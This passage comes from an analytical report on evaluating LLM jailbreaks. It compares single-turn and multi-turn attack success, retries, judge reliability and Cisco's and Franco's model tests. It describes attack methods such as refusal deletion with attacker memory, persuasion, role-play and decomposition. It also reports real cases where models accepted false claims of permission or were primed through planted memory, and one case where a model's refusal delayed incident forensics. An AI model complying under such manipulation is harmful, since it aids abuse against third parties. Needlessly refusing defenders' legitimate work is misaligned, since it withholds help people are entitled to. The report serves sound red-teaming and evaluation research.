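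A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten "harmful" verdicts in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. The drop disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness. They conclude that a single verdict overstates success. But requiring ten can understate it, because a judge that recognises a harmful reply 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of recognising it ten times in a row.

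### How much of the conversation an attack needs

If an attack depends on the conversation, removing part of the conversation should weaken it. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful attacks of up to five turns and deleted the attacker's earliest messages. They sent the remaining messages unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. On average, about half of the messages were enough to reach the original score. For two-turn attacks, their averages imply that the final message alone was enough in 54% of cases with one attack method and 64% with another.

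This suggests that many early turns helped the attacker find a message that works but did not need to be in the target's context for that message to succeed. The method may understate how much history is needed, because each shortened version gets a new reply and therefore another chance to succeed by luck. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give firmer estimates.

They also tested whether shortening the conversation history helps a stalled attack. Attacks that had failed after five turns got five more, starting either from the whole conversation or from the shortest history that reproduced the attack's best score so far. With X-Teaming, the overall success rate on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 13.8% to 22.0% with the whole conversation and to 33.9% with the shortened one. On Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, it rose from 46.5% to 54.7% and 63.5%, respectively. So extra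 context can make an attack less likely to succeed, perhaps because it includes refusals and failed approaches. But finding the shorter history takes additional calls to the target, so that method got more tries in the same number of turns.

*David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trained one AI agent to jailbreak another, found a similar result. On the hardest tasks, an attacker limited to a single message, but with more room for text, reached a peak success rate of 73.1% during training, while one allowed up to three turns reached 77.4%. Both attackers ended up writing short, direct messages.

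For some techniques, though, conversation makes a large difference. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that authorise payments, and counted an attack as successful when the agent made a payment it should have blocked. Attacks using forged records succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. For the other six kinds of attack, using several turns hardly helped. An average over all seven would therefore suggest that conversation helps attacks in general, when almost all of the advantage came from forged records.

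The best evidence that conversation in general helps is the smaller experiment by Song and colleagues, in which conversations succeeded more often than single prompts for the same requests. But each conversation had two to six turns, so it called the model several times. On Llama 3.1 8B, single prompts succeeded 8% of the time and conversations 20.8%. Four tries at the single prompt could have raised its rate to as much as 28%, depending on how the chance of success varied across requests, so either conversation or repetition could explain the result.

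### An attacker that remembers its failures

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that retries alone explain multi-turn success. In the system it describes, an attacker model writes a message and a judge model scores the target's reply. If the score is no higher than the best so far, the system usually deletes that exchange, including any refusal, from the conversation the target sees. Another model writes a short summary of what failed and why, and the attacker uses it to write the next message.

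Novikova and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of five runs. Each run allowed at most 20 messages to the target, including those later deleted. The table shows the results, averaged over two benchmarks.

| What happens to a failed exchange | Success within five runs |
|---|---|
| Deleted, and the attacker keeps a summary | 51.1% |
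| Deleted, and the attacker sees the judge's explanation | 48.3% |
| Deleted, and the attacker remembers nothing | 36.1% |
| Left in the conversation, and the attacker keeps a summary | 35.6% |

Memory added 15 points to the success rate for the same number of messages when failed exchanges were deleted, but it helped little when the refusals stayed in the conversation. Independent resampling can't explain the 15-point gain, because it treats each try as a fresh draw. Almost any form of memory seems to work, since the judge's explanation helped nearly as much as the summary. On GPT-4o, one run of the full system succeeded on 24.4% of the HarmBench requests, while the best rival method reached 15.6% in five runs, with up to five times as many messages.

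One of the two benchmarks has only 15 tasks but counts for half of the average, so a single task moves the figures in the table by 3.3 points, which is more than the 2.8-point difference between the two forms of memory. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and two Llama 3 models, all from 2024 and already old by the time of the study. The results show that memory helps an attacker, but not how well this attack would work on current models.

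The study's findings also conflict with Yang and colleagues' claim less than they first appear to, because that claim already allows for learning from refusals, which the memory makes possible. About half of the messages in the new system were failures that it discarded, and Novikova and colleagues describe the system as a limited form of resampling with memory. The conversations also did not move steadily towards success. On HarmBench, once a reply had scored above the lowest band, a higher score was little help in predicting whether the attack would later succeed.

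An attacker can delete refusals because a program that calls a model through a developer interface usually sends the whole conversation each time and can edit it first. Novikova and colleagues suggest that providers keep their own record of refused exchanges, which would give a monitor access to the refusals that the attacker had hidden from the model.

### What a fair comparison must equalise

The evidence suggests that repetition explains much of the gap between multi-turn attacks and single-turn tests that sample one reply, and that feedback adds to it. How much the conversation adds beyond that is uncertain and probably depends on the technique. To measure the conversation's effect, testers would have to equalise four things.

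A fair comparison should match the number of model calls, so a ten-turn conversation should be compared with ten single-turn tries, not one. Calls to helper models count as well. Novikova and colleagues gave every method 20 messages to the target, but their own system also called a judge and a summarising model at each step. Because calls also differ in length and price, some testers measure effort in dollars.

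A fair comparison must also give each attack the same number of retries, counting restarts, deleted turns and practice on other models. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewords a request with one that places it in a fictional scenario. On Vicuna, a small open model, rewording had a success rate of 64% when it could draw up to 25 replies, compared with 32% for the fictional attack, which could draw only one. When each could draw five, the rates were 16% for rewording and 66% for the fictional attack. Some of that reversal came from giving the rewording attack fewer starting points, so matching the number of replies does not by itself make two searches equal.

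If an attacker holding a conversation can read each refusal and adjust, an attacker sending single prompts should be able to as well. The human testers of 2024 had high success rates, but they differed from the automated attacks in too many ways to tell how much the conversation itself contributed.

Finally, the same judge should score both attacks, and it should not have guided either one. Novikova and colleagues used one judge model for both guiding and scoring, so their attacker could have learned to exploit its mistakes. Testers should also check the judge separately on long conversations and on single answers.

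The most direct test would give single-turn and multi-turn attackers the same memory of failed tries, number of calls and independent judge, then plot the success of both against the number of tries. Novikova and colleagues leave a comparison with repeated single-turn attacks at matched budgets to future work.

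## Fifteen commercial models tested both ways

In May 2026 Conley and Chang published the results of attacking 15 commercial models with both single prompts and multi-turn conversations. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. All of them are closed, meaning the public can use them but can't download them. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or roughly 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model.

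The two tests differed in retries and feedback, so they can't isolate the effect of conversation. But they show how much a model's ranking can depend on which test a buyer reads.

### Rates on the two tests

Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% on multi-turn attacks. The table shows ten of the models, ordered by multi-turn rate.

| Model | Single prompts (%) | Multi-turn attacks (%) | Difference (points) |
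|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.49 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 16.20 | +12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
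| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 |

The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The other five models, three more versions of Claude and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, all had multi-turn rates between 12% and 14%.

Single-prompt attacks succeeded about as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. The difference is larger between Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. Their single-turn attack success rates are almost identical, at about 34%, but their multi-turn rates are the lowest and highest of all 15 models.

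All three Nova models failed less often over several turns than in a single turn, which is unusual. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) describes Cisco's earlier test of eight downloadable models, all of which did worse over several turns, by between 10.5 and 73.5 points. The drops in the Nova models' failure rates are as large as many of the increases for other models, so a single-turn test does not always understate a model's failure rate.

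However, they don't show that Nova models are safer in conversation. An attacker with several turns can use the first to send a single prompt known to work, so given the same goals and prompts, having more turns can't make the attack harder. Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% is therefore the success rate of the particular multi-turn attacks Cisco used, and an attacker with a good stock of single prompts would probably do better with those.

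The single prompts may have happened to cover more of the subjects or techniques on which Nova models are weak. Another possible explanation is content filtering. In a post about Cisco's public leaderboard of model security, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley warn that some cloud providers apply filters that testers cannot switch off. Amazon sells Nova through its own cloud, so a filter may have stopped some of the multi-turn attacks, but the same filter would have had to let through a third or more of the single prompts. Cisco has published nothing that would show whether either explanation is right.

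Cisco's leaderboard score gives equal weight to resistance to single prompts and resistance over several turns, and this averaging hides the differences between them. Based on the figures in the table, Gemini 3 Pro would score 54.3 and Nova Lite 53.8, although their weaknesses are opposite. GPT-5.4 would score 86.3, in the leaderboard's "Excellent" band, even though about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded.

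### Grok with and without reasoning

xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast in two configurations, one that reasons before it answers and one that answers directly. With reasoning switched on, the multi-turn rate was 43.47% instead of 88.30%, and the single-turn rate was 23.98% instead of 34.15%. Conley and Chang used the same prompts and test software for both, and they call this the cleanest contrast within any model family they tested.

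The difference is far too large to be chance. This may be because a model that reasons has more opportunity to notice where a conversation is heading, but xAI may also have trained the two modes differently. A test that only switches the setting doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference is still a practical reason for customers to prefer the reasoning version.

Other evidence suggests that the result would not hold for every model, or even in every test of Grok. xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) reports a single-turn test in which the model answered 7% of harmful requests when it used reasoning and 5% when it didn't. When xAI added a jailbreak to the user's message, the rates were 2% and 0%. The card covers Grok 4.1, not the Fast version, but these small differences are in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort often made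 attacks more successful.

Microsoft's evaluations independently support the finding that the non-reasoning version is weak. In *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning*, a page in its catalogue of models for sale, Microsoft reports that its own evaluations found this version less safe than other models it offers in the same way, with a higher risk of successful jailbreaks.

Conley and Chang want developers to publish how settings such as reasoning, temperature and filter strictness affect safety. According to Cisco's summary of the study, they know of no public benchmark or model card that captures a configuration effect this large. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 had shown results for both modes side by side, but these came from single-turn tests, where the difference was slight, so a customer who read it would have had little reason to worry about the setting. For its *Grok 4.20 model card* (April 2026),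 xAI again tested the underlying model with single-turn jailbreak templates, though it also gave outside evaluators an early version to attack. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok 4.20 as separate products, so a customer may choose between them on speed or price without knowing that the choice could affect safety.

### Five strategies

Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies: Crescendo, role-play, decomposition, obscuring the purpose of the request, and reframing the request after a refusal. Decomposition splits a request into parts whose answers the attacker later combines.

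Across all 15 models, Crescendo succeeded least often, at 20.04%, and role-play most often, at 29.89%. The gap between the most and least vulnerable models was much larger, at 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points depending on the strategy. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly against all five strategies, so its high overall rate does not come from one weakness that xAI could fix separately.

The order of the strategies also seems to depend on the models. Role-play ranked first in Cisco's 2026 results but last in its 2025 test of downloadable models, which used the same five strategies. Its average success rate in 2025 was about 62%, while the other four averaged between 64% and 66%. Crescendo ranked last in Cisco's 2026 results but was the most successful strategy on most of the models that Zhang and colleagues compared. A developer that tested only against role-play because of Cisco's 2026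 ranking would be relying on an order that may not hold for its own model.

### What the difference between the tests measures

Conley and Chang describe their evaluation as "paired" and ran both tests on each model, but they drew the single prompts and the multi-turn attacks from different sets of requests. The 21.94-point rise for GPT-5.4 therefore combines the effect of conversation with the effect of different requests.

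Prompt selection also complicates the comparison. Cisco's researchers chose prompts partly for breadth and partly for their high success rates, and included difficult ones on subjects such as violence and self-harm. The harder the single prompts, the narrower the gap for GPT-5.4 would have been. The single prompts were also fixed in advance, while the multi-turn attacker could adapt to replies. Repeated tries may also account for some of the gap.

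When researchers have kept the attack the same, the average difference has sometimes been small. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the same attacks in both formats, and they succeeded 21.0% of the time as single prompts and 24.1% over several turns. Differences between models were larger. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, no attack worked only over several turns, but some worked only as a single prompt. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the design separates an attack's format from its content, which Cisco's doesn't.

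Comparisons between models on the same test are safer, since every model faced the same attacks or prompts. The evidence that GPT-5.4 is weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 against Cisco's multi-turn attacks is therefore better than the evidence that conversation made GPT-5.4 nine times as vulnerable. The ratio of nine is also sensitive to judging errors because its denominator is small. A single-turn rate of 2.74% is about 55 successful attacks, and if the judge wrongly counted 20 of them, the ratio would be 14.

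Cisco also tries to explain the gaps, arguing that developers that stress capability in public tend to have models with wide gaps, while those that stress safety tend to have models with narrow ones. Its own data give reasons to doubt this. In the 2025 study, Google's small Gemma model had the narrowest gap, and Chang and colleagues suggested that Google's emphasis on safety might be the reason, but in the 2026 study Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the widest. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 has a gap above the 15 points that Cisco treats as a warning sign, while its two smaller versions have gaps below that. With only five developers, a pattern like this could easily be coincidence.

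### How precise the rates are

Conley and Chang attach a margin of error to each rate. If a share *p* of *n* independent attacks succeeded, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For GPT-5.4, *p* is 0.2468 and *n* is about 466, which gives ±3.9 percentage points, or an interval from about 21% to 29%. This calculation requires the attacks to be independent, but they came in about 97 groups, which Cisco calls conversations, averaging 4.8 attacks each. If attacks in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the 466 results contain less information than 466 independent ones.

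The same problem arises in ordinary tests of models' abilities, such as reading tests with several questions about each passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for how far results within a group move together. When the groups are of equal size *m* and any two results in a group have correlation *ρ*, his formula amounts to multiplying the margin by

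√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

The margin for GPT-5.4 stays at ±3.9 percentage points if *ρ* is 0 and rises to ±5.7 if *ρ* is a moderate 0.3. If *ρ* is 1, every attack in a group has the same result, so only the 97 groups count. The margin is then ±8.6 points, and the interval runs from about 16% to 33%. Cisco has not published the correlation, but the right margin is probably between these extremes. Miller found that clustering made little difference to the standard error on one reading test and tripled it on another.

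How the attacks were grouped also affects how to read the failure rates. In the 2025 study, Cisco applied five strategies to each of 96 harmful goals. About 97 groups of nearly five attacks would fit the same plan, with one group per goal, but the 2026 report doesn't confirm this. If so, 24.68% is the rate per attack, and the share of goals achieved by at least one strategy could be anywhere from about 25% to 100%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share would be between about 11% and 54%. Cisco could calculate the exact figures from its records.

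Miller calculates the margin for the difference between two models as the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The 13.5-point difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 exceeds its margin whether all attacks are independent (±4.9 points) or only groups of attacks are (±10.6). The 3.3-point difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite is within its margin even if all attacks are independent (±3.8). Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate in this run, but a Claude model could well have the lowest rate in another. Miller also recommends comparing models question by question where both answered the same ones, which usually narrows the margin. That would require results for each attack, not just totals.

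The formula is unreliable for small groups of attacks. Most categories of harm in the multi-turn test had only five attacks per model. If a model resisted all five, the formula would give a failure rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. But a model with a true failure rate of 45% would resist five independent attacks about once in 20 tries. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the central limit theorem, on which the formula is based, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Conley and Chang acknowledge the weakness and advise readers to use the results for these small groups only as a guide to further testing.

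Pooling the results for all 15 models gives somewhat firmer figures by category. Attacks about bomb threats succeeded in 3.70% of 54 attempts, and attacks about murder in 61.33% of 75. But these totals don't show how an individual model's weaknesses vary by category. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), another multi-turn test, found that very vulnerable models failed in nearly every category, while more resistant ones were weak in particular categories. Attacks on MiniMax M2, for example, succeeded 10% of the time for violence and 70% for privacy.

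### Labels and interests

A margin of error accounts for chance in the choice of attacks, but not for mistakes in judging whether they succeeded. Conley and Chang took the success and failure labels from Cisco's existing records without rechecking them. They also do not report how much of the labelling people did or how often reviewers agreed. In the 2025 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, both wrote the multi-turn attacks and scored the replies, and Chang and colleagues warned of false positives and false negatives. Cisco may have used a better judge in 2026, but it has not published an error rate for one.

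Such errors could distort the ranking if they affect some models more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harmful help, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each model. Having people score a few hundred replies from each of the 15 models Cisco tested, without knowing which model wrote them, would largely achieve this.

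The labels also cover more than what is usually meant by harmful help. The single prompts include requests for profanity, and the multi-turn categories include branded content and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions (41.33% of 75 succeeded). A company may well want its chatbot to refuse these, but a headline rate that counts them along with help towards violence doesn't measure danger to the public.

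Cisco also tested the models without the filters and standing instructions of a finished product. Chang told Help Net Security that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*). That is plausible, but the study did not measure how much they reduce risk, which is the figure that matters most to a customer who uses them.

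Cisco stands to gain from high failure rates because it sells AI Defense, a product that tests models and adds guardrails to them. Its summary of the study argues that if no model is safe against repeated attack, protection must come from outside the model. In November 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced that the product would use a model from Anthropic, one of the five developers whose models Cisco had tested. The announcement came months after the report and is not evidence of bias in Claude's favour. But Cisco's interest in high failure rates and its business with a developer it ranks would make outside checks on its labels more useful than usual. CFO Dive asked the five developers for comment, and none responded immediately.

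Part of the ranking matches *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested newer models in a different way and also found Grok and Gemini weaker than Claude and GPT.

### Cisco's three proposals

European and American rules and guidance increasingly call for tests of how well AI systems withstand attack, but don't specify whether the tests should cover more than one turn, as Conley and Chang point out. They propose three practices to address this.

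They first ask developers to publish, with every new model, the attack success rate for each of the five strategies. Models differ widely within each strategy, which supports this request, and the breakdown would help a customer whose product is especially exposed to one strategy, such as a storytelling app that invites role-play. However, each figure would rest on fewer attacks. At Cisco's scale, a model faces about 90 attacks per strategy, so a rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about ±9 points at best. Developers would need to run several times as many attacks to detect modest changes between versions. They would also have to agree on what counts as Crescendo or role-play, because two companies could use the same label for attacks of very different strength.

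The second proposal is a release check on known weak spots. Among the single prompts, the most successful templates were what Cisco calls Imposter AI (37.50%), Soft Paraphrase (29.21%) and System Prompts (27.69%). The most successful types of content were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The developer would hold a release for review if the success rate for any of these six rose by more than 3 percentage points between versions.

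Checking for regressions is sensible, but 3 points is too small a threshold. Conley and Chang chose it to exceed the largest single-turn margin in their study, ±2.11 points, which applies to one model's rate on all 2,006 prompts. Comparing two versions combines two such margins, giving almost 3 points, and the margin for a single template is wider because each template covers only a fraction of the prompts. Suppose each version is tested on a fresh sample of 100 prompts from a template with a true attack success rate of 30%. An unchanged model would appear to worsen by more than 3 points about three times in ten. Using the same prompts for both versions would reduce these false alarms, but developers could then train against those prompts. The list of six also reflects averages over 15 models, so a developer should add its own model's weaknesses.

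Conley and Chang recommend manually reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction. In their study, this rule would flag eight models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, both versions of Grok and all three Nova models. The rule has some value as a prompt to look more closely, because when the gap is wide, one of the two rates would mislead a reader who saw it alone.

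The 15-point limit on the gap between single-prompt and multi-turn failure rates is a flawed safety check because a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests would pass. A developer could even bring a model like GPT-5.4 under the limit by making it worse on single prompts. The gap also depends on how difficult the testers made each set of attacks, so 15 points would mean something different on tests other than Cisco's. Even on Cisco's tests, the uncertainty is too large to place some models clearly above or below the limit. Assuming independent attacks, the gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 23 points for GPT-5.2, and from about 9 to 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which isn't flagged for review. A separate limit on each rate would catch the models that fail often, and the gap could then help explain why they fail.

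None of the three proposals includes the over-refusal rate. A developer could therefore satisfy all of them with a model that refuses every question about medicine or law. The temptation to do this would be strongest for specialised advice, one of the six weak spots on the release check.

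## Three Claude versions under persuasion, role-play and obfuscation

Companies that build on one developer's models need to know whether a new version resists attack as well as the one it replaces. In a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent the same harmful requests to three Anthropic models. The study first appeared in June 2026, covering Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Franco later added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September.

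Attacks that all three models faced succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest model. Franco concludes that resistance fell between the two Fable versions, mainly because Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable to persuasion. Resistance probably did fall, but the size of the drop is much less certain because the attacker also changed between the two rounds of testing.

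### Four kinds of attack

The 7,826 requests cover ten categories of harm, from fraud to child safety. An open model without the usual refusals wrote the attacks, so the attacker would not withdraw on ethical grounds, which Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had done in other studies.

It used four methods. In tree search, the attacker writes several versions of a prompt, a scoring model rates the replies, and the attacker develops only the best versions, for up to three rounds. In iterative rewriting, the attacker reads the latest refusal and rewrites the prompt, up to 12 times, with eight runs in parallel. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewords the request once, without feedback, for instance with an appeal to authority, a role-play or a hypothetical. Static templates make one of six fixed changes to the request, such as encoding it, splitting it into pieces or wrapping it in a stock role-play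 script. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66 | 4.70 | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Static templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |

Iterative rewriting covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a software fault stopped the run, so its results are a poor basis for comparing the two models. Franco dropped the method for Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

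The bottom row averages two different kinds of attempt, since a tree search attempt can involve ten or more prompts and a persuasion attempt involves only one. The average also doesn't measure the share of requests an attacker could get answered by using both methods, which is between 8.75% and 16.38% for Fable 5.1 and between 5.02% and 5.44% for Fable 5, depending on how much the successes overlap.

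Static templates almost never worked. The table counts attempts, and each request was tried with six templates. Even if every success was on a different request, the templates succeeded on only 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 (80 successes) and 0.2% against Fable 5 (17 successes). A single persuasive message did better than six templates on both models, so the advantage of persuasion doesn't come from extra tries.

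These templates are old and widely known, and developers have had years to train against them. Franco did not try them on Fable 5.1 or combine obfuscation with other techniques, as a determined attacker would. The role-play result is even narrower because it covers only a stock script, which failed. The persuasion attack includes role-play tailored to the request as one of its strategies, but Franco doesn't report its success separately.

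### Why framing is harder to screen than encoding

If a reader asks the detective novel's chatbot for the murderer's name as a row of numbers, a filter can turn the numbers back into letters and find the name, because there are a limited number of common codes to check. But if a reader claims to be the proofreader, there is nothing to decode. A real proofreader would type the same words, and nothing in the conversation proves who is typing.

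A filter could block everyone who makes such a claim, but most of them might be telling the truth. If 990 of every 1,000 people who say they have permission to test a computer system really do have it, blocking them all would stop 10 attackers and turn away 990 legitimate users. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, reports that a refusal delayed the AI company Hugging Face's response to a break-in in July 2026, when its main cloud model would not analyse the forensic evidence.

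Screening answers instead of questions works better when the answer is dangerous no matter who receives it. It works less well in computer security, where the same code may help a defender or a thief. One alternative is to check users' identity outside the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a second configuration of the same model, Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

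Franco's study reports no success rate for the same requests put plainly, so it can't show how much the persuasive wording added. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School included that control in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, they wrote two prompts of similar length, tone and context, only one of which used the principle. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total.

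Persuasion raised the average compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The smallest increases were 7 points, for flattery and for returning a favour. The largest was 36 points, from 47% to 83%, for commitment, where the user first got help with an easier, related request. In the example the researchers give, the commitment version had two exchanges and its control had one, so part of this increase may come from having an earlier answer in the conversation.

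The 35.3% figure is a poor guide to how often these models help make drugs, because Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot and kept only the substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. Persuasion has the most room to change the response to such borderline requests and might have no effect on requests that a model always refuses. The increase itself is well established, since each prompt had a matched control. The effect depended heavily on how the researchers worded each principle, so the results don't rank the principles by strength.

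All three models reasoned before answering. Their reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them, but persuasion still worked on average. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (*Call Me A Jerk*, 2025) found a larger increase in compliance, from 33.4% to 72.1%, in an earlier experiment on GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before answering. They think reasoning models resist better, though the earlier experiment also included an easier request, to insult the user.

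### What attackers do in practice

In August 2026 Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs that hackers had left behind while using tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed the logs online by accident. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. In many cases, users got help without further checks after claiming to own the equipment or calling the work a security competition or a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws).

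In one case, a man wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses under the name of an old social site. The model objected that people who had never signed up would be misled by a message about "their" account. The man replied, in effect, that the recipients were former users of his site. The model accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objection. It also made up an explanation, which he had not offered, for why the lists carried other companies' names.

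Other users avoided arguing with the model. One wrote a claim of authorisation into the model's persistent memory, so it applied to every later session. The operators of an attack toolkit called Hephaestus divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents and gave them neutral instructions, so no single agent's task looked like an attack. Splitting a request into pieces failed in Franco's static test, where one prompt contained all the pieces, but splitting a project across sessions and agents is harder to detect because each part can be ordinary programming.

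Models did sometimes resist. One helped a user build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test his own network. It objected only after he had the basic tool, as signs grew that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions belonging to other people. Another model repeatedly asked a would-be bug hunter for proof of permission and refused to change a live system, but it sometimes continued when the user repeated that the work was for a bug bounty. A third user met persistent refusals and switched to an uncensored model, which complied.

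We can't calculate a failure rate from these logs, because they come from people careless enough to leave records and Cisco Talos does not report how many requests the models refused. Some of the users may also have had the permission they claimed. The logs still help show which attacks matter, because these users had real goals and chose their own methods. Most of them didn't need a method as elaborate as tree search.

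### How the judges change the ranking

During the attacks, Franco used a scoring model to flag replies that looked harmful. Five judge models from five companies, none of them Anthropic, then reviewed each flagged reply, and an attack counted as successful only if it got at least four votes. The panel rejected many of the flagged replies. It confirmed only 15.5% of those from iterative rewriting against Opus 4.8, but 93.8% of those from tree search against Fable 5.1.

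Franco kept every vote and recalculated the results under other rules. The table gives the success rates for tree search and persuasion together.

| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 (%) | Fable 5 (%) | Fable 5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.39 | 4.45 | 9.91 |
| Two | 9.91 | 4.13 | 9.75 |
| Three | 8.68 | 3.53 | 9.35 |
| Four | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| All five | 1.37 | 0.82 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 is the most resistant model under every rule, but the order of the other two depends on the rule. Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, while Fable 5.1 does three times as badly as Opus 4.8 if the vote must be unanimous.

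The lenient rows depend mostly on the first-stage scorer. Nearly every flagged reply got at least one vote, so a model's rate in the top row is close to the share of its replies that the scorer flagged. For tree search against Fable 5.1, Franco instead used the attacker model as the scorer. The panel confirmed a high share of that scorer's flags, which may mean that it flagged only clear cases and missed others. The panel saw only flagged replies, so it could remove false alarms but not recover harmful replies that the scorer had missed.

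The strictest row, which requires all five judges to agree, depends mostly on one judge. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20.0% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four judges ranged from 58.3% to 66.5%. Going from four votes to five removes 76% of the successes against Opus 4.8 but only 50% of those against Fable 5.1. Both rates fall, as Franco argues they would under a shared panel, but the unequal drops contradict Franco's claim that the gaps between models stay intact. Perhaps Fable 5.1's harmful replies were more plainly harmful, or Gemini reads the two models' styles differently. People would have to read a sample of replies from each model to tell.

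The choice of panel had already changed the results once. Franco first used three judges, required two votes for a success, and counted 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5. But one judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the replies it reviewed, so a reply nearly always needed only one more vote. With the five-judge panel, the counts are 1,315 and 620.

### Refusals that contain the answer

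Franco read a small random sample of Fable 5.1's replies to persuasion that the judges had unanimously called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark and then gave the substance of what the user had asked for. One reply declined to help with emotional abuse but then listed the tactics as things to recognise. A judge that reads only the opening, or searches for apologetic phrases, will record such a reply as a successful defence.

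Other cases are less clear. A list of manipulation tactics also helps people protect themselves, and whether it counts as harmful help depends on how much it adds to what a self-help book offers. Franco thinks the panel was right to count these replies. However, the sample contained only unanimous verdicts, which are probably the clearest. It left out successes with four of five votes, which made up about three-quarters of the successes against Opus 4.8 and half of those against Fable 5.1.

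### Replies with nothing in them

Many attempts produced no text. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will have a low failure rate even if its answers are no safer.

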